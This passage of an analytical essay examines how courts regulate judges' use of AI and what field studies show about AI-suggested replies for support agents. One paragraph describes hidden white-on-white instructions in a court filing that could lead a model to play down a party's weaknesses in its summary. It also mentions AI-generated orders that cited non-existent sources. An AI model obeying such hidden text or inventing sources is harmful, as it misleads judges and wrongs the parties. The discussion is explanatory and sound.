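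A more practical objection is that the experiments removed most of what makes judging difficult. They settled the facts and supplied every relevant source, whereas the AI output in the faulty American orders misstated the facts of the case and cited sources that did not exist. Posner and Saran's results show that current models can apply clear law to agreed facts, but trial judges spend much of their time finding out what the facts are.

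Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who also worked on the Northwestern survey, describes a more realistic test in *Judging AI* (2025). He loaded about a thousand documents from a voting-rights case into an AI system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and asked it for findings on one of the claims. Only two or three of the 12 pages it produced were relevant, and some dealt with parties who had already left the case. The system applied the same legal standard as Rodriguez, but he suspects it did so only because the side proposing that standard had filed more briefs.

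Newer models would very likely write a more relevant draft. The suspicion about the briefs is more worrying, because checking citations would not reveal that kind of error when every document is real. Rodriguez ran the test only after publishing his own findings, so the AI draft could not influence them. He suggests that judges could also use AI to question a finished draft. Drafting first protects judges from adopting the AI's output before forming their own view, though it saves less time.

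### What courts allow

Most court rules allow AI to help with a judge's work but not to decide cases. They differ on which tasks count as help.

| Rules | Judges may use AI to | Judges may not use AI to |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec's courts (September 2026) | Correct, rephrase or translate their own text; find information in specified sources; do some administrative work | Reason about the law, analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome, or draft those parts of a decision |
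| Canadian Judicial Council (October 2026) | Organise documents, summarise, improve their own text, build timelines of undisputed facts; with independent verification, look for inconsistencies in evidence or find the usual range of sentences | Settle questions of law or fact, assess credibility, exercise discretion, decide guilt or sentence |
| England and Wales (October 2026) | Do supporting tasks with approved tools; pilots cover summaries, transcripts, timelines and document analysis | Decide outcomes, or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion |
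| US federal courts (interim guidance, July 2025) | Do tasks that each court is encouraged to define | No outright ban; the guidance warns against delegating decisions |

Quebec's rules are the strictest. The province's chief judges declared that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, "même en partie" (even in part) (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026). But it can be hard to separate polishing a judge's prose from changing the reasoning. Suppose a judge writes that a witness "was vague about the dates" and asks a chatbot for a clearer sentence. If it returns "the witness was unreliable about the dates", it has changed a finding on credibility, and a tired judge may miss the change because the sentence reads better.

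Quebec's judges can use AI to polish less of their writing than the list of permitted uses suggests. The Canadian Press reports that they have no approved, secure AI tool and should not give AI tools draft judgments or notes on ongoing cases. Until the courts approve a tool, judges can use AI to polish a speech or a letter, but not a judgment.

Judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal are also subject to the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, described in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (Vernier, 2026). The Council classes using AI to look for inconsistencies in the evidence as high-risk, but allows it if the judge verifies the result independently. Quebec's ban on using AI to analyse facts or assess evidence seems to prohibit this use. A cautious judge would follow the stricter text, but rule-writers disagree on whether comparing two witness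 statements is clerical work or judging.

The judiciary in England and Wales is more open to AI. In a May 2026 speech, the Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice there, predicted that AI would enter every part of judges' work and make justice faster and cheaper (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026). The government has given judges a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the justice minister told Parliament (Sackman, *Courts*, 2025). On October 9, 2026, the judiciary issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which promises a "cautious but positive" approach. Judges may use only approved tools that store data in the UK and have no access to the web. A central steering group assesses new tools and uses before they go ahead, Scottish Legal News' *England* reports.

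The statement's main safeguard is that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). This is easy for a corrected paragraph, but checking a summary of 300 pages means reading all 300. The judiciary's existing advice does tell judges always to read the underlying documents (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*). A judge who does so saves little reading time, although the summary may still help with finding things again later. Relying on the summary instead saves hours but breaks the rule, and nobody else is likely to find out.

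The same guidance warns that a party can hide instructions in a filing as white text on a white background, which software reads but people don't see. If the hidden text instructed a model to play down a weakness in the party's case, a judge who read only the model's summary would have no reason to suspect it.

The English guidance also advises against using AI to research unfamiliar law, the task for which US judges use it most. But the warning is mainly about public chatbots, and many of the US judges were using research tools attached to a legal database, so the guidance and US practice differ less than they seem to. These tools can still misdescribe a ruling, but the judge can open the ruling to check.

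Neither Canada nor England generally expects judges to disclose that they used AI, though the Canadian Judicial Council asks courts to be open about the systems they deploy. Disclosure might lead parties to suspect every sentence of a ruling in which the judge had used AI only to correct the grammar. But without disclosure, the losing side has no particular reason to check the judge's citations, and in the American cases the parties found the errors.

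### American rules stall, European duties wait

US federal courts have only temporary guidance on judges' use of AI, which they issued on July 31, 2025, about a week after both faulty orders had come to light. A letter to Grassley (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025) summarises the guidance, which recommends verifying all AI output, using extreme caution on new legal questions and considering whether to disclose the use of AI.

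The proposed Rule 707 that the letter describes would cover machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert witness, not what judges do in their chambers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving their efforts to write AI rules, amid worries about burdens on lawyers, the speed of technical change and how to define AI. An American litigant's protection therefore still depends largely on which judge hears the case.

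The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, mostly regulates systems and the organisations that supply or use them. An AI system counts as high-risk if its purpose is to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from rulings, do not. The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or reverse its output. The court must give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. (EU data protection law separately restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.)

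Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

Placing duties on suppliers addresses a weakness in the other rules, which leave each judge to make up for the tool's faults. But high-risk status depends on what the supplier intends the system to be used for. A product sold to courts for legal research clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a general chatbot does when a judge uses it for the same research, which is how several of the problems in North America began.

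### Can anyone do the overseeing?

All of these rules rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green thinks this reliance can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. The policies assume that people can tell good advice from bad, but most of the research he surveyed found that people do this poorly.

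Green argues that an oversight rule that doesn't work is worse than none, because it reassures people. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial tool and answer critics by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If the tool then causes harm, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who chose the tool and the company that built it. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice, and the public should be able to review and reject its justification.

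Much of the evidence from the bail courts supports Green's argument. About 90% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they were free to override. In Dane County, though, the commissioners' decisions were arguably better than the score's recommendations, and law students in the California experiment caught most of the Default Assistant's errors, so people can supervise some tools on some tasks. A duty to verify citations is reasonable because checking that a case exists takes a minute and has a clear answer. Green's argument is much stronger for summaries, since checking that a summary is fair takes nearly as long as doing without it.

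Quebec's approach partly avoids the problem by banning the uses that are hardest to supervise. Green's objection is weaker against a rule that bans a tool than against one that allows it under human supervision. The ban still needs enforcing, however, and a judgment won't show whether the judge privately asked a chatbot who should win.

Oversight rules are meant to catch errors, but they also keep a named person responsible for the decision. Under the principle in the Quebec arbitration case, the parties are entitled to have that person hear them. Dropping the duty of oversight because people perform it badly would leave nobody answerable. Green could accept this and still object that responsibility means little when the losing party suffers from the error and the judge can't be sued, is unlikely to face discipline and had no realistic way of spotting it.

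Some courts have begun to do part of what Green asks. The English pilots tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report* (2026) describes the court's own trial, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026 with 22 judges, about 11% of its bench. The judges were all volunteers, who may be more skilled with AI than their colleagues or more trusting of it. A trial that small could also easily miss a rare but serious error, such as an invented precedent in a $120 million judgment.

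## AI-suggested replies in software support

A customer support agent makes many small choices in every chat, often with more than one chat open, and soon sees how the customer reacts, whereas a bail judge makes one decision about each defendant and never learns whether a detention was necessary. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied what happened when support agents received suggested replies for thousands of their choices.

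The agents worked for a Fortune 500 business software company and its subcontractors. Most were in the Philippines and answered questions from American small business owners about matters such as payroll and account access. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and most of that time went to working out what was wrong.

The company scored agents on the length of their chats, the share of problems they solved and whether customers would recommend them. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20–40% of an agent's pay. The software stored every message, but managers had time to review only a small fraction of the chats. They often told agents to improve a weak number, such as time per chat, without explaining how.

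### An assistant trained on the best agents

The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and could copy, edit or ignore them. An outside AI company had built the assistant on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It trained the model further on past chats labelled with their results, and gave extra weight to chats by top agents.

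The right reply often depends on something the customer said earlier. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the first version of the study, gives the example of a customer who can't track an employee's hours on business trips. The feature should work in the premium software, so the agent needs to find the fault, but a customer with the standard version needs to upgrade. The AI assistant suggested nothing when it had too little training data on a topic, and 30–40% of chats normally had no suggestions.

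The data cover 5,172 agents and 3 million chats from September 2019 to June 2021, but only 1,636 of the agents used the assistant. Each had to take a three-hour online course first, and only two people taught it, so members of the same team got access at different times, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results after access with the change in other agents' results over the same months, adjusting for experience.

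### Mostly a gain in speed

Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 0.30, or 15%, from 1.97. Nearly all of the gain came from handling more chats per hour. Before the assistant, agents handled about 2.4 chats an hour and solved 82% of the problems, which gives 2.4 × 0.82 = 1.97. With it, they handled 0.37 more chats an hour, which at an unchanged success rate would add 0.37 × 0.82 = 0.30 solved problems. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

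The small margin of error understates the uncertainty in the 15% estimate. Other standard methods for the same comparison gave gains of 0.22 to 0.58 problems an hour, or roughly 11–29%. Managers also chose who got access first and might have favoured their stronger agents. When the researchers used the date of the first adoption in each agent's team instead of the agent's own date, the gain was larger, at 0.55. The company had run a small randomised pilot in August 2020, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they compared the 22 pilot agents who received the assistant with other agents and found a gain of 0.20.

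All of these estimates are positive, and the differences between agents are large. The researchers ranked agents on speed, problems solved and customer ratings over three months, and separately grouped them by time in the job.

| Skill before the assistant | Extra problems solved per hour | Time in the job | Extra problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
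| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

After two months, agents with the assistant performed as well as agents without it did after more than six months. Weaker agents' messages also became more like those of the strongest agents, which fits the idea that the assistant was passing on the best agents' methods. The gains in the bottom row of the table are too small to distinguish from zero.

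The assistant's effect also depended on the type of problem. Chats about payroll and accounts, which made up half the total, became about 11% shorter. Chats on moderately rare topics shortened the most, by about 14%, and those on the rarest topics by about 12%. Agents already knew how to handle common problems, and the assistant had few examples of very rare ones. It had enough examples of moderately rare problems to help agents who had seen too few of them.

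Customers wrote friendlier messages and asked for a manager almost a quarter less often. But their survey ratings hardly changed, although *Generative AI Can Boost Productivity Without Replacing Workers* (Savchuk, 2023) reported that the surveys also showed happier customers.

The study compares agents with and without the assistant. Nobody tested the assistant alone, so the study can't show complementarity, meaning that agents and the assistant do better together than either does alone. In 2020 the company could hardly have let the assistant handle customers alone, since it had no suggestion in a third of chats. The missing comparison matters much more with the language models of late 2026.

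### Following more over time

Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted an agent as following a suggestion if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. On average, agents followed 38% of suggestions, far below the 88% of release recommendations that judges followed in the mid-Atlantic city. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a judge who rejects a recommendation to release someone has made the opposite decision, while an agent who ignores a suggestion may still send the same solution in other words.

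The agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month solved 0.43 more problems an hour, about twice the gain of those who followed the fewest (0.21). Following suggestions may have caused the larger gain, or the agents who followed them may have had the most to learn or been quicker to improve for some other reason. Even the agents who followed the fewest suggestions improved by about 10%, perhaps because they used the links to documents or took an idea from a suggestion without copying its wording.

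Agents also followed the suggestions more often over time. The third who followed them least started below 20%, and their rate had risen by more than half after five months. The third who followed them most stayed just above 50%. Agents with over a year in the job started at 30%, compared with 37% for newcomers, but caught up within five months. People usually keep using what helps them, so the rise is some evidence that agents found the suggestions useful. However, top agents' rate rose as fast as everyone else's, although they gained almost nothing.

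### When the assistant went down

Agents who work faster with an assistant may have learned from it or may depend on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that people learn less about navigating when they follow GPS directions than when they use a traditional map. In the first version of their study, they said they could not tell whether agents were learning or merely following recommendations. In the later version, they use the assistant's technical failures to distinguish the two.

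On September 10, 2020, an engineer testing how much traffic the system could handle crashed it, and almost no chats received suggestions for a time. Other failures lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, chats should have gone back to their old length if agents had only been copying the suggestions, but stayed shorter if agents had learned from them.

The table shows simple averages of the study's weekly estimates, compared with chats of about 42 minutes.

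| Time since the agent got the assistant | Change in chat length, assistant working | Change in chat length, assistant down |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 0–5 | −4.4 minutes | −1.6 minutes |
| Weeks 6–12 | −3.8 minutes | −5.5 minutes |

When the assistant was working, agents saved time from the start. During outages, they saved little time if they had just begun using it, but more if they had used it for several weeks, as would be expected if they were learning from it. The researchers conclude that part of the gain was durable.

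In the later weeks, however, agents seem to have saved more time during outages than when the assistant was working. Learning can explain why they stayed fast without it, but hardly why they would get faster. Part of the explanation may be that chats in the outage comparison were already getting shorter before agents had the assistant, by about two minutes over ten weeks. If that trend continued, it would account for roughly 2.3 of the 5.5 minutes saved during outages. The remaining 3.2 minutes would still be most of what agents saved with the assistant working.

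Outages were rare, so the estimates vary widely, from two minutes saved in one of the later weeks to almost nine in another. Customers who wrote in during an outage may also have had different problems. The researchers know only how long these chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem. An agent without suggestions might have ended a chat sooner by giving up.

Agents who had followed the most suggestions were faster during outages, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no improvement among those who had followed the fewest. They think agents learn by trying a suggested reply and watching how the customer responds. An agent who never sends a more sympathetic message can't find out that customers like it, which resembles the selective labels problem in bail. The contrast between the two groups is not clear-cut, because the agents who followed the fewest suggestions also had much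 shorter chats in two of the later weeks. Agents who are keen to learn may also be more willing to try suggestions.

The outage test is decent evidence against sudden dependence, since agents in general were no slower during outages than before they had the assistant. It is much weaker evidence against slow skill loss, because the outages were short and the estimates stop about three months after agents got access. A newcomer who has never diagnosed a fault alone might cope for an hour without the assistant but not develop the judgement of a colleague who had to learn without help.

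Direct evidence on long-run learning and deskilling is still scarce. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of a trial at the e-commerce company Alibaba, leaves both to future research. A good test would be to randomly assign some new agents to work with an AI assistant for a year, except on regular days without it. On those days, researchers could compare the problems these agents solved with those solved by agents who started at the same time and never had the assistant.

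### Why top agents followed advice that didn't help

Among the most skilled fifth of agents, the share of problems solved and customers' ratings both fell slightly with the assistant. Some of this decline may have happened without AI, because agents who rank near the top for three months have probably been a little lucky, and their results would then tend to fall. The researchers found no strong sign of this effect in problems solved per hour, but they don't report the same check for quality. But quality also declined slightly among agents with more than a year in the job. That group wasn't chosen for its recent scores, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

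Automation bias is one possible cause. But top agents followed suggestions at about the same rate as others, so they still rejected most of them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the study doesn't separate copied suggestions from edited ones. Top agents may have relied on the assistant too much or used its suggestions without adapting them to what they knew. The measure could also count a top agent as following a suggestion when they typed their usual answer, because the assistant had learned from such answers.

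Pressure to work fast is another possible cause, but the data only partly support it. Top agents handled slightly more chats an hour, but their chats were no shorter and they solved no more problems per hour. This change would raise a bonus based on chats per hour and lower one based on the share of problems solved.

Effort may be a better explanation. Copying an adequate reply takes less thought than writing an excellent one, and if pay stays about the same, the agent benefits from an easier shift. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suspect that top agents were choosing the easier option.

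These agents may not have noticed any loss of quality. If an agent handles 190 chats a month, about the average for agents with the assistant, a drop in the share of problems solved from 90% to 88% means about four more failures a month. But chance alone typically moves the monthly number of failures by about four in either direction, so even with quick feedback on each chat, the agent would need many months of records to spot the change.

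Top agents therefore seem more likely to have taken a sensible shortcut than to have shown automation bias, but the published results aren't enough to tell. The company stored both the suggestions and the agents' messages, so experts could rate a sample of suggestions without knowing which ones agents had used, then check whether top agents accepted poor suggestions as readily as good ones.

The assistant learned from top agents' chats. If those agents increasingly send its own suggestions, later versions will have fewer new answers to learn from, for instance when a software update creates a new fault. Agents' scores don't measure this loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline during the study. Agents who joined later, and so started with a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined early. But the rollout lasted only months, and the company's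 products were fairly stable.

Top agents also had little financial reason to supply new answers. According to the first version of the study, the company did not pay them for their contribution to the assistant, and bonuses depended on how agents performed relative to one another. Under that arrangement, a top agent who writes an unusually good reply helps train an assistant that improves the work of competing agents. The later version describes bonuses for meeting targets instead, but managers warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them.

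Brynjolfsson told Savchuk that a smart company would pay and keep its best workers so that the system can go on learning from them. But higher pay alone wouldn't stop them from copying the AI's suggestions. One manager described a more direct solution, already used at some contact centres, in which skilled agents review the suggestions and write better ones as part of their job.

### Fewer bad days and fewer very good ones

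The software company's agents, especially new ones, were less likely to quit with the assistant. That suggests they liked it, but the company may have given it to people it expected to stay. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas asked agents directly at a US company that delivers prepared meals. Its customers write or call about late deliveries, refunds and ingredients.

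In 2021 the company gave its chat agents an assistant that suggested replies, such as an apology or an offer to help. The company randomly chose each agent's start date between January 18 and September 29. At the end of every workday, agents reported whether they had worked on chat, email or phone, and rated their mood on a seven-point scale from "very unhappy" to "very happy".

On average, agents with access to the assistant reported worse moods than those without it. However, agents who worked only on chat became happier. Those who also answered emails or phone calls became less happy, and the drop came on the days when they worked without the assistant. Zhang and Narayandas think these agents had got used to easier work on chat and so found the other channels more frustrating than before. The company randomised start dates but not channels, so agents who switched between channels may have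 differed from the rest in other ways.

An agent may dislike working without the assistant even if they work just as fast. The outage test could not detect this kind of dependence.

The assistant also narrowed the range of agents' moods. Leaving aside very happy days, it roughly doubled the odds that an agent would report a neutral or happy day instead of an unhappy one. But among happy days, it cut the odds of a very happy one by about 60%. In interviews, agents said solving customers' problems was rewarding in itself. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that if the job becomes a "mere clicking exercise", agents may be unsure whether they or the AI helped the customer. They didn't test this explanation, and agents may also have worried that the assistant would replace them.

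Customers saw little sign that agents were clicking on suggestions indifferently. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises the same researchers' analysis of more than 250,000 conversations by 138 of the company's agents. With suggestions, agents replied 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy. Newer agents gained the most, as at the software company. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that customers' mood clearly improved when agents had been in the job for less than about six months, but the improvement for more experienced agents could have been due to chance.

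Better replies barely improved the mood of customers who were complaining again about the same issue, because the usual cause was a recurring fault, such as a delivery problem, that neither the agent nor the assistant could fix over chat.

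## AI suggestions in Alibaba's after-sales service

The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a much larger trial than the prepared-meal company's. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues report that customers rated their chats higher but came back with the same problem just as often.

### Mostly refunds

The chats took place on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, where merchants sell to the public. A customer with a problem first talks to a chatbot, which looks up the order and offers a fixed set of solutions. If that fails, the customer can reach a human agent, who works for Taobao rather than the merchant and also handles disputes. About 77% of the chats concerned refunds and 14% shipping fees, and most of the rest were about exchanges, resending goods or repairs.

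These agents have less discretion than a bail judge. Taobao's procedures list approved solutions for each type of problem, and some solutions need the seller's agreement. An agent mainly decides what the problem is, which solution fits and how to explain it. Identifying the problem takes 36 seconds on average, and the whole chat takes nearly eight minutes.

TechNode's *Taobao aligns refund rules with Pinduoduo in attempt to draw in users* (2023) reports that from December 26 Taobao could settle some refund requests itself, using data on a store's quality and complaints, which gave merchants less influence. The study's data start on the same day, so the new rules applied throughout.

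The assistant analysed the order and the customer's earlier contacts, then drafted two messages for the opening of the chat, one describing the problem and one proposing a solution. For example, the first might give the status of an exchange and the second offer to speed it up. The agent could send a draft with one click, edit it or ignore it. The assistant gave no help after the opening stage.

### How agents used it

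From January 23 to February 19, 2024, Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 agents chosen at random, while another 3,045 worked without it. Agents in both groups had been in the job for less than a year, and for about four months on average. The study covers 2.56 million chats, about 1.13 million from the trial and the rest from the four weeks before it.

Agents with access used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats, sending it unedited in 17.1% of chats and edited in 4.4%. Averaged over agents' working days instead of chats, the usage rate was 28.7%, and unedited use was about three times as common as edited use. Of the agents, 17.9% never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat.

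Agents' use of unedited suggestions rose steadily over the four weeks, while their use of edited ones stayed about the same. Agents may have learned that the suggestions were good, or they may have begun to read them less carefully. They were not very selective, using 22.8% of the suggestions that fitted the type of problem they recorded at the end of the chat and 19.1% of those that did not. The comparison is rough, because the researchers sorted suggestions by keyword and counted a vague one as fitting only if it was the customer's first contact. Still, careful checking should have produced a wider gap.

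Alibaba surveyed agents five months later, and two-thirds of the 834 who answered said they tended to follow the assistant at busy times. But during the trial, agents used it slightly less when they had more chats open.

Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, so there was no comparison group for studying longer-term effects. A few months later, Taobao began testing an AI agent that talks to customers directly while a person monitors it, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

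### The effect of access and the effect of use

Comparing chats in which agents used a suggestion with chats in which they didn't would be misleading. Agents with low ratings used the assistant most, so the assistant would seem to lower ratings even if it had no effect.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not gives the effect of access, whether or not agents used it. Access raised the average customer rating by 0.042 stars on a five-star scale. But it raised the share of chats with a suggestion by only 22.8 percentage points on the days that had ratings. If the assistant affects ratings only when agents send its suggestions, the whole improvement must come from that share:

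effect of use = effect of access / increase in use = 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184 stars

This estimate compares using the assistant in every chat with using it in none. It applies to agents who use the assistant when they get it, so it can't predict what would happen if Alibaba required the 17.9% who never used it to start.

The division is valid only if access affects ratings solely through use of the suggestions. An agent who reads a suggestion and types a different reply based on its idea would break that condition, because the agent benefits without counting as a user. Ni and colleagues checked for this by looking at agents who had access but never used it. Reassuringly, these agents did not identify problems any faster, but their ratings rose by 0.039 stars, almost as much as the 0.042 for everyone with access. The 0.039 could be due to chance, but the check can't rule out that access raised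 ratings in some other way. The 0.184 is therefore less reliable than the 0.042.

### Faster and friendlier

| | Average | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating | 3.46 stars | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Customers giving one or two stars | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
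| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | 38% | No change | No change |

The time savings are small in absolute terms. Using the assistant saved about 10 seconds in identifying the problem and 19 seconds over the whole chat. Agents with access did not handle more chats per day, whereas nearly all of the gain at the software company came from handling more chats.

Customers also had less to do. With the assistant in use, they sent shorter messages, fewer photos and more brief replies such as "okay". Agents replied about 6% faster over the whole chat and also replied faster in its final stage, when the assistant was no longer active. They spent as much time typing as before, so they don't seem to have put in less effort.

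Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that customers of the prepared-meal company who had just come from a chatbot sometimes suspected that a very fast reply came from another bot, and that slower replies improved their mood. Taobao's customers also start with a chatbot, yet their ratings rose. The savings of a few seconds may have been too small to make them suspicious.

### Gains at the bottom, losses at the top

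Results differed greatly between agents. Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial and divided them into fifths.

| Agents by earlier rating | Chats with a suggestion used | Rating before, with access later | Rating during the trial, with access | Estimated effect of access on rating | Effect of access on repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
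| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 | 0.0 points |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 | −0.1 points |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

Access helped every group identify problems faster, but it clearly shortened whole chats only for the lowest and middle fifths, by about 6% and 2% respectively. The software company's assistant also helped weaker agents most, while top agents there gained almost no speed and their quality slipped slightly. The estimated loss in quality is much larger at Alibaba, where the share of dissatisfied customers rose by 7 percentage points among top agents with access. Both this increase and the increase in repeat contacts were statistically significant.

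The estimated effects of using the assistant are even larger. For the lowest fifth, going from never using it to always using it would raise ratings by 2.14 stars. For the highest fifth, the same change would lower ratings by 1.51 stars and raise repeat contacts by 4.1 percentage points.

The top agents don't seem to have noticed this. In the later survey, 61% of agents with the highest performance rank agreed that the assistant improved their service quality, not far below the 67% in the two lowest ranks.

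### Distraction, bad advice or hard cases

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted top agents' routines. Agents typically have two or three chats open, and one customer waits while the agent writes to another. Using the assistant increased the time top agents spent in other chats by about a quarter, although this was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The clearest increase came in the final stage of the chat. Top agents also took about 9% longer to reply, and their customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to return within ten minutes, with no clear increase in later returns. Customers who came back within ten minutes probably had an unfinished conversation, since a promised refund would hardly have had time to go wrong.

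Other research makes the explanation plausible. *When More Is Less* (Goes, Ilk and colleagues, 2018) found that handling several chats at once at a large American service company led to longer delays and fewer solved problems, both of which made customers less satisfied.

But the distraction seems far too small to explain the loss. Across the trial, doubling the time an agent spent in other chats was associated with a rating about 0.16 stars lower. On that basis, an increase of a quarter would lower the rating by about 0.05 stars, while the estimated loss from using the suggestions is 1.51 stars. The 0.16 is only a correlation and may understate the harm, since agents may choose to leave the customers who would be least bothered by waiting, but it would have to understate the harm nearly thirtyfold to explain the loss.

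Top agents also switched to the same kinds of chats as other agents. About half of their switches were to a chat in its opening stage, where the assistant was active, compared with 49% for agents in the middle fifth, whose ratings did not fall.

Top agents used the assistant less than half as often as the weakest ones, which counts against another possible explanation, over-reliance. But they were not much better at choosing when to use it. They used 19.7% of the suggestions that fitted the recorded problem and 15.5% of those that did not. These rates imply that about a third of suggestions did not fit, so top agents sent an ill-fitting one in roughly 5% of their chats. For those chats alone to lower the average rating by 0.28 stars, each would have to lose more than five stars, but the most a rating can fall is four.

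Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, a researcher on the study, earlier gave a broader version of this explanation in Tuck School of Business' *How Gen AI Can Boost Customer Service*. She thought the suggestions were less sophisticated than what top agents would have come up with themselves, so relying on them led to worse solutions. That could apply to every suggestion they used, not just the ill-fitting ones. But for this explanation to hold, a blander opening message would have to lower the rating of each of those chats by about a star and a half.

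Harder cases are not a better explanation. Top agents may get more difficult customers because Taobao's matching software takes past performance into account, but that would apply to top agents with or without the assistant. The mix of problems was also nearly the same for strong and weak agents, with refunds making up about 77% of chats for both, and suggestions fitted the recorded problem about equally often for the two groups. However, these categories are broad. Refunds for unopened parcels are counted together with refunds for disputed faults, which the assistant may handle badly.

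### A lucky month

The estimated effects of use are hard to believe at face value. Adding 2.14 stars to the lowest fifth's earlier average of 2.18 gives 4.32, well above the top fifth's 4.01. That would mean drafts for the opening of a chat could make the worst agents better than the best. The estimates divide the effect of access by a low rate of use, which magnifies everything in that effect, including any change the assistant did not cause.

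One such change is a change in luck, which may also have affected the software company's top agents. An agent who normally averages 3.7 stars might reach the top fifth after a month of unusually easy customers, then fall back with or without an assistant. Unlucky agents in the lowest fifth would tend to improve in the same way. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* describes how matching groups on their earlier results can create this kind of bias in before-and-after comparisons.

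Chance could explain a sizable part of these changes. Agents who later got access had received about 38 ratings each before the trial, and individual ratings vary so much that an average of 38 is typically off by about 0.3 stars. If agents' averages follow a bell curve, errors of that size would lower the top fifth's rating by about 0.15 stars, around half of the estimated loss, and raise the lowest fifth's by about 0.2 stars, a quarter of the estimated gain. Chance may explain more than a quarter of that gain, because low-rated agents had fewer ratings, which made their averages less reliable.

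A randomised trial can remove this problem, since top agents without access should have been just as lucky beforehand. But the published model adjusts only for each agent's usual level, the day and a few working conditions, not for the separate before-and-after change in each fifth of the comparison group. As the table shows, the estimated effects on ratings are close to the raw before-and-after changes among agents with access, so they may still partly reflect luck.

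Luck could also produce the pattern of distraction. An agent might reach the top fifth after a month with few interruptions, then spend more time in other chats once conditions returned to normal. Time in other chats did rise among the top fifth and fall among the bottom fifth.

Some evidence does suggest a real loss among top agents. Ni and colleagues say the results hold when they rank agents by other measures, such as speed, and luck with speed should affect later ratings much less than luck with ratings would. Quality also declined slightly among the software company's top agents, which makes some real loss more plausible. Alibaba has the data to largely settle the question by comparing top-fifth agents with and without access during the trial.

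Weaker agents probably gained, but the size and cause of the top agents' loss are in doubt. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, because even its top agents were newcomers. Ni and colleagues recommend tailoring the rollout to agents' skill. Monitoring top agents' results would be sensible, but taking the assistant away from them would be premature, especially as they already ignore most of its suggestions.

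### What a five-star rating leaves out

The lack of change in repeat contacts is one of the trial's firmer results. The data rule out an effect of access to the assistant much larger than 0.4 percentage points in either direction, compared with an average repeat-contact rate of 38%. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not change what agents could offer. It could help an agent refuse a refund more quickly and politely, but the customer would still not get the refund.

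Customers may still have benefited, because getting the same refund with less typing and fewer photos is better service. Repeat contacts are also an imperfect measure of whether the agent solved the problem. Some customers may come back to ask about a refund that is already on its way, or to argue with a correct refusal. Others give up without a refund and never return, which counts as a success.

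Higher ratings are weaker evidence of good decisions, because only the customer gives them. A customer who receives an undeserved refund will probably be pleased and has no reason to contact customer service again, so the chat would look perfect on both measures even though the merchant lost money.

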